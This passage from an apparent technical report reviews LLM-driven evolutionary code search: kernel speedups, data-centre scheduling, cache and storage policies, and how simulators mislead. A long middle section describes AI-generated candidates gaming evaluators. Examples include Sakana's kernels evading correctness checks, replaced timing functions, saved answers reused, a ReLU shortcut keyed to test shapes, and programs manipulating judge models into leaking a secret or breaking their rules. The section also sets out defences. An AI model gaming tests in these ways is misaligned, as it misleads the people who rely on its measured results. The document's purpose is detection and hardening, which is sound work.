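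Language models have seen no code for Meta's MTIA chip in training, so the system adds the chip's manuals to the prompt, which lets it write code for MTIA. For Meta, having a kernel can matter more than how fast it runs. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of the steps that prepare a model's inputs, Meta may have to run that preparation on separate servers. The extra network traffic adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100 milliseconds.

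Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an engineering blog post, also gives results for whole models. One advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs handled over 60% more requests in the same time than a version that already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries. A 60% rise in throughput means 37.5% less time per request, so the improved kernels must have taken at least that share of the original time. Training of another model on MTIA became over 25% faster, so the kernels improved there must have taken at least 20% of the original time. The post doesn't describe the baseline for the training result or say how many kernels changed.

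These figures are much larger than Gemini's 1%, but Meta worked on many kernels and on newer chips, while the Gemini search tuned one rule for one kernel. Meta may also have to optimize its kernels again often, since it plans four generations of MTIA chips in two years and expects kernels for one generation to underperform on the next.

### Speedups that customers report

In a progress report from May 2026, Novikov and colleagues write that Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Klarna's engineers, who credit "deep architectural rewrites", so the new model may not do the same computation as the old one, in which case the doubling is not comparable with a kernel speedup. Neither account gives the hardware, the model's size, its original speed or the measure of quality. Oak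 Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve on GPU kernels for its Frontier supercomputer, but its statement doesn't include a speedup.

According to the same progress report, AlphaEvolve gave Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, a roughly fourfold speedup in both training and running neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*, write that the main bottleneck was the Ewald summation, which adds up long-range effects between atoms. Schrödinger's code often did this in simple sequential loops. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with matrix products that a chip can run in parallel, and the speed score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30. Every candidate also had to pass the company's correctness tests.

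Loops of this kind leave most of an accelerator idle, so a large gain is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the search would do against expert kernels. The score rose by a factor of about 3.8, which is consistent with the almost fourfold speedup in training if the score measured the whole calculation. If it measured the summation alone, the two figures agree only if the summation had taken nearly all of the training time. Sanu and Nawalgaria don't say which it measured, or name the hardware. Schrödinger plans to try AlphaEvolve next on custom GPU kernels, where the existing human-written code is much stronger.

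## Scheduling, caching and chip circuits

A kernel search can time each candidate on the chip that will run it. Google can't try thousands of scheduling rules on live data centres, because a bad rule would delay real work. Searches for such rules therefore usually score candidates in a simulator.

### Stranded resources in a data centre

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free CPUs and memory. A machine with six free CPUs and no free memory can't accept another job, so the six CPUs sit idle. Engineers call these stranded resources. Avoiding them is a packing problem in which each machine is a bin with two capacities. The problem is harder because jobs keep arriving, and Borg has to place each one without knowing what comes next.

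The evolved rule ranks the machines that can run a job. Novikov and colleagues published the rule in full. It uses two fractions:

c = CPUs the job needs / CPUs free on the machine

m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg picks the machine with the highest score, although it also takes other objectives into account. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory.

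| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 2 CPUs, 4 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 5 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 6 CPUs, 1 GB |
| 2 CPUs, 4 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.00 | nothing |
| 16 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 28 GB |

The machine with 4 CPUs and 8 GB scores higher than the one with 8 CPUs and 5 GB. It would still have room for another job of the same kind, whereas the other machine would have six CPUs left but almost no memory. The terms m/c and c/m produce this preference. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when the job takes the same share of both resources, and it grows quickly as the shares move apart. The machine with 8 CPUs and 5 GB is better for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 2.5 GB, which scores −3.00 there and about −4.8 on the other machine.

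The terms c and m favour emptier machines. The rule therefore ranks two machines with room to spare above the one that the job would fill exactly. Best fit, a common packing heuristic, would choose the exact fit. The search tuned the rule to Google's mix of jobs and machines, so the rule may not suit another company's data centres.

The search started from Google's existing rule and used a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. The team then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had never used, found that it beat the old one, and deployed it on the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed that it continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

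Novikov and colleagues write that these measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't give the simulated gain for comparison or explain how they separated the rule's effect from other changes in the workload. Even so, this is one of the best-supported engineering results for the method, because it was backed by both a held-out test and measurements on the live system.

Google chose the evolved rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the placements. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule performed better, though they give no figures, and that it was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can use the formula to work out by hand why Borg preferred one machine to another. The engineer can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory, and add a safeguard, whereas finding a similar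 fault in a neural network would take a test that happened to trigger it.

### Barbarians at the Gate

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, tried OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems. Different students at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the searches in the summer of 2025 with different models and settings, so the results are not a controlled comparison between problems. The paper describes four cases in detail.

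One problem concerns spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. The task is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible, and each switch between machines adds a setup delay. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the work done so far with a steady pace. A 10-hour job due in 20 hours should have three hours of work done by hour six. If it has less, the policy takes any available spot machine, however briefly it may last. With a setup time of 15 minutes, a machine that disappears after 20 minutes adds only five minutes of work. The evolved policy tracks how stable spot machines have been recently and, if the deadline allows, waits for a more reliable one.

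The search used 30% of the traces (records of when spot machines were available), and the team reported results on the full set. If the full set includes that 30%, only part of the test data was held out. A second search covered several cloud regions. No published policy existed for this version, so the team compared the result with its own adaptation of Uniform Progress, which is a weaker test than a comparison with an established policy.

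Expert placement is a problem in serving mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Popular experts can overload their GPUs, so a balancing program copies them and spreads the copies out. OpenEvolve started from an open-source program by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 540 milliseconds to rebalance. An unpublished program from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds using a zigzag pattern. For eight experts with loads from 8 down to 1, it gives 8, 7, 6 and 5 to GPUs 1 to 4, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the same GPUs in reverse order, so each GPU has a load of 9. OpenEvolve found the same pattern and a faster way to compute it, which took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the loads equally well. The language models had probably not seen the lab's program in training, since it was private.

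This speedup applies to the balancing program, not to the model it serves. If a server rebalanced once a minute and had to wait for the result, saving 16 milliseconds each time would cut its total time by less than 0.03%. The evolved program matters more if loads change so quickly that the server has to rebalance many times a minute.

In the database case, a query sends each row of a table to a language model. The server can reuse work when consecutive prompts begin with the same text, so putting shared columns first and grouping similar rows saves computation. In a table of film reviews, for example, each prompt could begin with the film's description, and reviews of the same film could be placed together. A table with n rows and m columns has n! × (m!)ⁿ possible orderings, far too many to try for a real table. The baseline was a published program that groups rows by their most valuable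 shared entries. OpenEvolve produced a program that achieved about the same rate of reuse but reordered the table faster, mainly by counting the entries once instead of repeatedly.

The evaluator for this case combined two goals:

score = 0.5 × (share of text reused) + 0.5 × 1/(1 + running time).

If the running time is in seconds, cutting it from three seconds to one raises the score by 0.125, as much as reusing an extra 25 percentage points of the text. Yet reuse saves expensive model calls, while the reordering takes a few seconds of ordinary computing. In December's follow-up paper, Cheng and colleagues give weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which make the same cut worth about 1.3 percentage points of reuse. Even if a simulator measures both quantities perfectly, poorly chosen weights can lead the search to the wrong compromise.

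The last problem is choosing the order in which a database runs transactions so that the whole set finishes sooner. Some transactions have to wait for others because they use the same data. In the online version, the scheduler has to work quickly and can't revise its choices. Starting from a random order, OpenEvolve arrived at the best published method, which samples a few transactions and picks the one that adds the least time. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the language models had seen that method in training. In the offline version, the scheduler can rearrange a whole batch before it starts. OpenEvolve found a new method that tries each transaction in every position and then swaps pairs. Its gain is measured against the online method, so part of it comes from being allowed to rearrange the batch.

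The follow-up ran three search systems with two newer models, three times each, for 100 iterations per run. The table lists the main results reported in the text of each paper.

| Problem | Gain, October | Time and cost, October | Best gain, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | 7% more savings | 5 hours, under $20 | 6% more savings |
| Spot instances, several regions | 26% lower cost | 1 hour, up to $5 | 17% lower cost |
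| Expert placement | 5 times as fast | 5 hours, under $10 | 13 times as fast |
| Database queries | 3 times as fast | 1 hour, under $7 | 3 times as fast |
| Offline transactions | 34% less time | under 2 hours, under $20 | 60% less time |

The costs exclude the few hours to few days that people spent preparing each problem. The gains are also less precise than they look, because the papers' own figures are sometimes inconsistent. The October paper also gives 48% for several regions, a factor of 2 for expert placement and 20% for offline transactions. The 60% reported in December may be a rise in score rather than a cut in time. The best configuration's average score was about 56% higher than the baseline's. If the score is proportional to speed, the batch takes about 36% less time, which is close to the 34% reported in October.

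Some of the gains also did not reappear consistently when the searches were repeated. On the spot-instance problem with one region, both GEPA configurations beat Uniform Progress on average, but OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse than it with either model. OpenEvolve's original win had taken 400 iterations, four times as many as in the repeated searches. The October paper reports a tie with the best human design on a problem about copying data between clouds, but in December no configuration matched that design on average.

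From these cases, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method suits problems with a small, separate piece of code to improve, such as a scheduler, a cache manager or a load balancer. It works less well for protocols spread across many machines, because several parts have to change together. The evaluator must also check that a candidate still does the same job. This check is easy for a load balancer that sends every request to a copy of the same service, but impossible in general for arbitrary rewrites of a database query.

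Evaluations also have to be fast. In one attempt at compressing a model's weights, each evaluation had to compress the whole model, and a 12-hour search did little more than tune existing settings. Cheng and colleagues expect little benefit from a language model if a standard optimisation solver can already handle the problem.

### Circuits, caches and storage

Google has also used AlphaEvolve in designing its chips. Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, which synthesis tools turn into logic gates. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power use. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, a value that never exceeds 255 needs only 8 bits, so a circuit that carries it on 10 wires wastes two of them.

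TPU designers checked that the rewritten circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But synthesis tools used later in the design independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. The result still shows that a language model can improve a circuit early in the design, in the form that engineers read and edit.

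In the May 2026 progress report, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, adds that a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve went into the chips' silicon. The report doesn't give the saving in area or power, or say whether synthesis tools would also have found the circuit.

The same report says AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, where earlier efforts took months. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the replacement policy decides which data to remove when the cache is full. The report gives no figures, but *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same result. They connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator, and scored policies by how many instructions the processor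 completed per clock cycle.

On 11 workloads recorded at Google, the policy from the two-day search was 8.2% faster than the simple rule of removing the least recently used data, while the best earlier policy was 2.9% faster. On SPEC 2006, an older, heavily studied set of benchmark programs, the policy from an 18-day search was 8.0% faster than that rule, compared with 7.0% for the previous best. Gupta and colleagues estimate that people needed three to five times as long to make comparable advances.

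These gains were all measured in simulation. The two-day search ran 20 million instructions of each of the 11 workloads, and the final test ran 75 million of each of the same workloads, so the policies weren't tested on new programs. ChampSim also doesn't report the chip area a policy would need or how fast its circuits could run. People had to check by hand that the policies were practical to build and stayed within the storage limit.

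One storage problem in Spanner, Google's distributed database, is that it writes more data to disk than its users asked it to. Spanner uses a log-structured merge-tree, which collects new data in memory and writes it to disk in sorted files (*RESYSTANCE*, 2026). A background process called compaction later merges these files and removes duplicates, which means rewriting data that is already on disk. Write amplification is the ratio of the data the database writes to the data users asked it to write.

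According to the May report, AlphaEvolve improved Spanner's rules for compaction and cut write amplification by 20%. If write amplification had been 10, each terabyte of new data would now cause 8 terabytes of writing instead of 10. Compacting less often is an easy way to reduce writing, but reads then have to search more files and can slow down sharply. The report doesn't give read speeds before and after the change, or specify whether the 20% was measured on live databases. It also reports that separate work on compilers cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

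### How simulators mislead

A simulator can leave out an effect that decides whether a design works. In an early cache search, Policy12 appeared to beat the best published policy by 3% to 4% because it kept some writes out of the cache. On a real machine these writes would have gone to main memory, but in the simulator, ChampSim, they disappeared, which left the simulated memory with less work. ChampSim has a check against this, but the compiler removes it from the optimised version that Gupta and colleagues needed for speed. ChampSim also replays recorded instructions without computing their results, so the lost data never produced a wrong answer that could have exposed the error.

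Evaluators can also fail to account for the hardware or time a design needs. Researchers often estimate a cache policy's hardware needs from the number of bits it stores. *CacheFit* (2026) measures the circuits themselves in its evaluator and reports that ranking policies by stored bits gives the wrong order. The transaction simulator in the Berkeley study treats every operation as taking the same time, though these times can differ in real databases.

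Shortening a simulation to save time can distort the results. Simulating a billion instructions of one SPEC program can take over 12 hours, so Gupta and colleagues used shorter runs during the search, but some gains disappeared in longer runs.

The recorded workload may also be out of date or come from the wrong kind of use. Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on SPEC 2006, was 9.5% slower than the simple rule on Google's workloads with prefetching on (a feature that loads data before the processor needs it). Large cloud programs have far more code and switch between tasks more often than the SPEC programs. A search scored only on SPEC would therefore have kept improving policies that make Google's workloads slower. The Berkeley team saw a similar effect with spot instances, where a search using only one availability pattern produced policies that did worse on others. Google's test on recent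 workloads guards against this at the time of deployment, but the test needs repeating because the mix of jobs keeps changing.

Replaying a record also assumes that everyone would have behaved the same way under the new rule. The spot-instance traces come from a market in which few customers, if any, followed the evolved policy. If thousands of customers waited to request machines in the same stable periods, those periods would no longer be stable. In a data centre, teams may respond to recovered capacity by submitting larger jobs, or may change their requests to suit the new ranking.

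Cheng and colleagues recommend a cascade of evaluators that ends with the real system. Few projects have completed that last step. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares five such projects, including the Berkeley study and AlphaEvolve's scheduling work, and notes that only some report tests on a real cluster and only AlphaEvolve reports use in production. A company that can deploy a new rule on part of its fleet can test it fairly directly by running the old rule on similar machines over the same weeks and comparing how much capacity each leaves stranded.

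## How candidates exploit the evaluator and how to catch them

The cache policy that scored well because the simulator lost its writes exploited a flaw in the evaluator. Evaluators that run candidates on real chips also have flaws, and a strong search is likely to find them because it selects candidates only by score.

If one candidate in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator, a run of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of including one, a run of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a run of 100,000 is almost certain to include one. A real improvement may make a well-tuned kernel a few percent faster, while a kernel that skips its work can appear 100 times faster. That kernel will rank first in the program database and become a parent of many later candidates.

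Candidates can exploit the evaluator by accident. A bug that makes a kernel ignore half of its input also makes it faster, and the search will keep the bug if the tests miss it. A better language model can make the problem worse because it has learned more about how test programs work.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. It published the kernels, so others could test them.

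Users on the social network X found almost at once that one kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. They traced the discrepancy to Sakana's evaluation code, which passed some kernels that had not computed the answer.

Sakana confirmed the problem within days. It said the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and had also exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, tightened its evaluator and said it would revise the paper and its results.

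A claimed speedup this large should have prompted more checks. Large speedups are possible where PyTorch performs an operation in many small, wasteful steps, but its matrix products already use NVIDIA's tuned libraries, so they can't be made 100 times faster.

### How common exploitation is

A year later, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA counted the exploits in agent-written kernels in *SOL-ExecBench*. They had agents work in rounds on 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Each round's agents could build on valid solutions from earlier rounds, much as in an evolutionary search. Automatic checks and a language model reading the code flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

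| Type of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing an answer saved during the correctness check | 67 | 1.6% |
| Three rarer types | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row covers the rest of the 589. Of the three rarer types, two run work in parallel in ways the benchmark forbids, and the third stops doing the calculation once it has passed the first check.

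Lower precision is the least clear-cut type of exploit. Some problems don't need all 32 bits of a number, and Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to use fewer if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. The other types, which make up about 8% of submissions, are harder to defend. The true rate of exploitation may be higher than 14.5%, since the count includes only what the checks caught.

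Both exploits and slow baselines can inflate speedups. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each. They asked seven language models, without any search, for five solutions to each problem in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel problems.

KernelBench compares kernels with PyTorch running in full 32-bit arithmetic. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can do matrix products up to eight times as fast in a slightly less precise mode called TF32, which a PyTorch user can turn on with one setting. A kernel that merely uses this mode looks like a major improvement, so Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline too. They also added hidden tests that multiplied the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

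With the hidden tests and the new baseline, the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from an average of 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered its average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. On chains of operations, the new baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The slow baseline was therefore the larger problem for tasks dominated by matrix products.

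The largest false speedup was on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original test inputs contained no negative numbers, so returning the input unchanged gave the right answer. GPT-5.5's kernel did this when the input had the same dimensions as the test case, and scored a speedup of 374 times. It failed when the hidden test reversed the signs. The kernel computed ReLU correctly for inputs with other dimensions, so a test that varied only the dimensions would have missed the shortcut.

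Some other failures were mistakes rather than exploits, such as a variance formula that loses accuracy on large numbers. Three problems were faulty because their correct output was always zero. GPT-5.5's solutions to them just returned zero and scored speedups of up to 235 times. No correctness test could reject these solutions, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the problems.

After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number before the corrections, so the share that still beat it is unknown. They had two language models read the code of all 453. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers judged four of these to be real exploits and two to be legitimate. When they withheld the test inputs from the prompt for those four problems, the new solutions did not contain the exploits.

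The rate of four in 453, less than 1%, probably understates how many kernels were wrong. One of the two models flagged eight more that used incorrect algebra but passed because their errors fell within the tolerance.

One of the four exploits distorts the measured speedup more than the correctness of the answer. The kernel computes a running product of 32,768 numbers and stops when the product reaches zero, which is correct for all finite inputs. The test numbers are so small that the product reaches zero within about 150 steps, so much of the 4.3-fold speedup would disappear on inputs whose product stays above zero. The hidden tests couldn't reveal this because Zhang and colleagues timed the kernels only on the original inputs.

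### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues gave it. The goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and the evaluator approximated the overlap by numerical integration. The search always ended with a highly irregular function whose overlap the evaluator overestimated, which produced impossibly high scores.

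The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The overlap is then a finite sum that changes linearly between shifts by whole steps, so checking those shifts is enough to find its minimum exactly. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds on several related problems.

One problem is whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, explains in a post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale* that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed within a tolerance, and that AlphaEvolve exploited this.

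A candidate can pass such a test by crowding vertices together, because their distances from a faraway vertex are nearly equal. The repaired score divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If one point is 1 unit from a vertex, and a second point is a small distance s from the first, at right angles to the line joining the first point to the vertex, their distances from the vertex differ by about s²/2. Dividing by s² gives about one half however small s is, so moving the points closer no longer helps. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant vertices for each vertex, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

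In another case, a score better than the proven optimum exposed the flaw. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can have, given its share of possible links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. Between some points, the curve of true minimums arches above the straight line, so the evaluator left out the area between them. The search placed its points to make this omitted area as large as possible.

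Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a provable bound. As the share of links rises, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. The evaluator then counted only what could be proved from the 100 networks, and the search converged on the correct curve.

For a problem about points lying on lines, the evaluator avoided rounding by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This makes the check exact but rules out some arrangements. For the kissing number problem, the evaluator kept decimals but required the total overlap between spheres to be below about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough for a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. A tolerance is safe when a proof like this shows that an approximate solution within it can be made exact.

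Candidates can also exploit a language model inside the evaluator. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that identified a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model was instructed not to reveal it, but AlphaEvolve found programs whose questions got the model to reveal it anyway. The researchers stopped the leak by restricting the model's replies to yes or no, but many of those replies were wrong.

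In a logic puzzle, cheap models played guards who answer questions under fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time but averaged $83 because the guards made mistakes. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs reached the full $110 without solving the puzzle, by telling the guards to abandon their rules and tell the truth.

### What each defence catches

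No single check covers all these cases. The table sets out the main defences and their gaps.

| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | answers that pass only because of rounding or tolerance | a goal that the user specified wrongly |
| Fresh inputs for every run | answers saved from an earlier run | shortcuts that work on all inputs of the same kind |
| Separating the grader from the candidate | changes to the timer, tests or reference program | flaws in what the grader measures |
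| Hidden tests | code that relies on features of the known tests | errors that appear only on other inputs |
| Physical speed limit | impossible speeds, whatever their cause | false gains that stay within the limit |
| Whole-system measurement | component gains that don't speed up the full job | effects smaller than the measurement noise |
| Code review by models and people | suspicious code that passes every test | subtle errors and code that reviewers can't read |

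Fresh inputs must differ from earlier ones in every way that a candidate could use to recognise them. Lin and colleagues randomise the values, copy the inputs before each timed run and move them to new memory addresses. They also run each submission in its own process, which protects later submissions from interference. The candidate still shares that process with its own timer, so they check afterwards that the timing functions are unchanged.

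Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible time for each problem from the chip's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. This limit can help catch exploits even when no one knows how they work.

The ReLU kernel's input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so reading it and writing the result moves 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that actually did this work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

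A large speedup over PyTorch is not suspicious in itself. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than 10 times the minimum time set by that limit. A time below the limit leads to a review rather than automatic rejection, because the limit is calculated only from the dimensions of the data, and a kernel may legitimately save work when the values have a special pattern.

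A test of the whole system is harder to fool, since a kernel that skips its work will usually damage the model that depends on it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 31 kernel-writing tasks from real changes to AI software and put the generated kernels back into that software. It checked each kernel on its own, then measured the accuracy of the AI model running on them and the end-to-end running time. On average, the language models that wrote the kernels completed 18.71% of tasks and preserved accuracy in 47.65% of cases, with almost no overall speedup.

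These tests are better suited to finalists than to every candidate, because ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a gain as small as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

Reviewers often disagree about what counts as an exploit. Between them, Zhang and colleagues' two models flagged 48 of the 453 kernels, but they agreed on only six. Most of the disagreements concerned edge cases, such as how a kernel treats invalid numbers. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench hid precompiled machine code inside the source, so reading the source alone is not enough to catch them. Lin and colleagues have a person inspect any kernel before it becomes a new baseline, because an exploit in the baseline would distort every later score.

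Defences can also exclude legitimate optimisations. SOL-ExecBench forbids kernels from using several streams, the separate queues of work on a GPU, because candidates had used them to run work that the timer didn't measure. The rule also prevents some legitimate kernels from using several streams to run faster.

### Alternating attack and repair

Developers usually repair an evaluator only after someone notices an exploit. In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated both the search for flaws and the repairs in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents use a computer's command line. Leading models could pass 323 of these tasks (16%) without doing them.

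One method for hardening an evaluator uses three agents. The first tries to pass the evaluator without solving the task, and the second repairs the evaluator to block any exploit the first finds. The third then tries to solve the task honestly, and the system keeps the repair only if this third agent succeeds. The attacking agent can read the evaluator's code, which helps it find flaws that a later attacker might discover by other means. Agents working on different tasks also share their repairs.

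On one KernelBench task, the attacking agent slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own kernel. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's, so this produced a false speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts, agents that couldn't see the evaluator's code never did this. Running the two programs in separate processes prevents the exploit.

Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacks and repairs, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then supplied the attacks for the final test. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded, with and without a description of a known exploit.

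| Benchmark | Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | known exploit | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | no hint | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | known exploit | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | no hint | 39% | 17% |

The Terminal Bench figures cover 77 varied command-line tasks. The KernelBench figures come from a single task, although the 100 problems in that part of the benchmark share the same evaluator. An attack on KernelBench counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12 times, so the 0% doesn't rule out smaller false gains, such as those from lower precision.

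Zhong and colleagues also generated the KernelBench attacks only once and scored the same kernels with each version of the evaluator, so the attacks couldn't adapt to the repairs. An evolutionary search could adapt, because it sees a new score after every attempt. The agent that could read the code was still finding new exploits when the KernelBench run stopped after 14 rounds. The repaired evaluator is much stronger, but a long search might still find a way to exploit it.

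The repairs also blocked honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the final evaluator at first rejected every honest solution in the test. The team had replaced the third agent with a fixed reference solution to save time. That solution didn't use the standard method of loading custom kernels, so it still passed after the repairs blocked that method. The team then had the repairing agent relax the checks, which restored the pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions to 98%, the same as before the repairs. The test attacks still failed.

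Some tasks need a different test environment. One asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the isolated environment where the test runs, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no change to the evaluator's code would let it distinguish the two.

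## Testing whether evolution produced the gain

A sound evaluator can show that the final program is better than the seed, but not what caused the improvement. The search may have found a new algorithm, or only retuned the constants of an old one. A newer language model might have written the same program in a single attempt. The person who posed the problem may have contributed most of the improvement by choosing what the search could change. If the scores are noisy, the winning program may have scored highest by chance.

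Someone who only wants to use the program can ignore most of this. AlphaEvolve's algorithm with 48 multiplications, for example, is correct however the search found it. The source of the gain matters to a team deciding whether to build or pay for an elaborate search system when a simpler one might do.

### AlphaEvolve's ablations

An ablation reruns a system with one component removed. Novikov and colleagues did this for AlphaEvolve on two tasks, the search for matrix-multiplication algorithms and the kissing number problem. They tested five reduced versions on the matrix task:

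- no evolution, where the model always receives the original seed
- no background information in the prompt
- a single small language model instead of a mixture
- edits to one function only, the routine's definition of error
- no evolution of the prompt's instructions

Novikov and colleagues tested only the first two on the kissing number problem. Every reduced version did worse than the full system, and they conclude that each component contributes significantly.

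The version without evolution must make all its improvements in a single edit of the seed program. The full system took 15 successive edits to reach its final matrix routine, so it isn't surprising that the version without evolution did worse. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it leaves the value of islands and MAP-Elites untested, because no version kept evolution but replaced the database with something simpler, such as always editing the best program so far.

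Each setting also had only three runs. If two settings were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second by chance in one comparison out of 20. Novikov and colleagues averaged over several targets, which makes their result more reliable than a single comparison of this kind. But both tasks are mathematical, so the ablations give no direct evidence about kernels or scheduling.

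### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two methods much simpler than evolutionary search. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, shows the model three chosen at random from those that ran successfully, asks for 20 more, and starts over after ten rounds. Neither method selects programs by score until the end.

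The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method had $20 per problem for calls to Gemini 2.5 models, and all used the same short prompts. The table gives six of the results. AlphaEvolve's figures come from the white paper, and its budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
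|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

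Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five.

The study covered three other domains. The first was a set of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. In six of them, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, while random sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two. The second was a set of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In the third, designing scaffolds (programs that combine several model calls to answer a question), the ranking depended mostly on noise.

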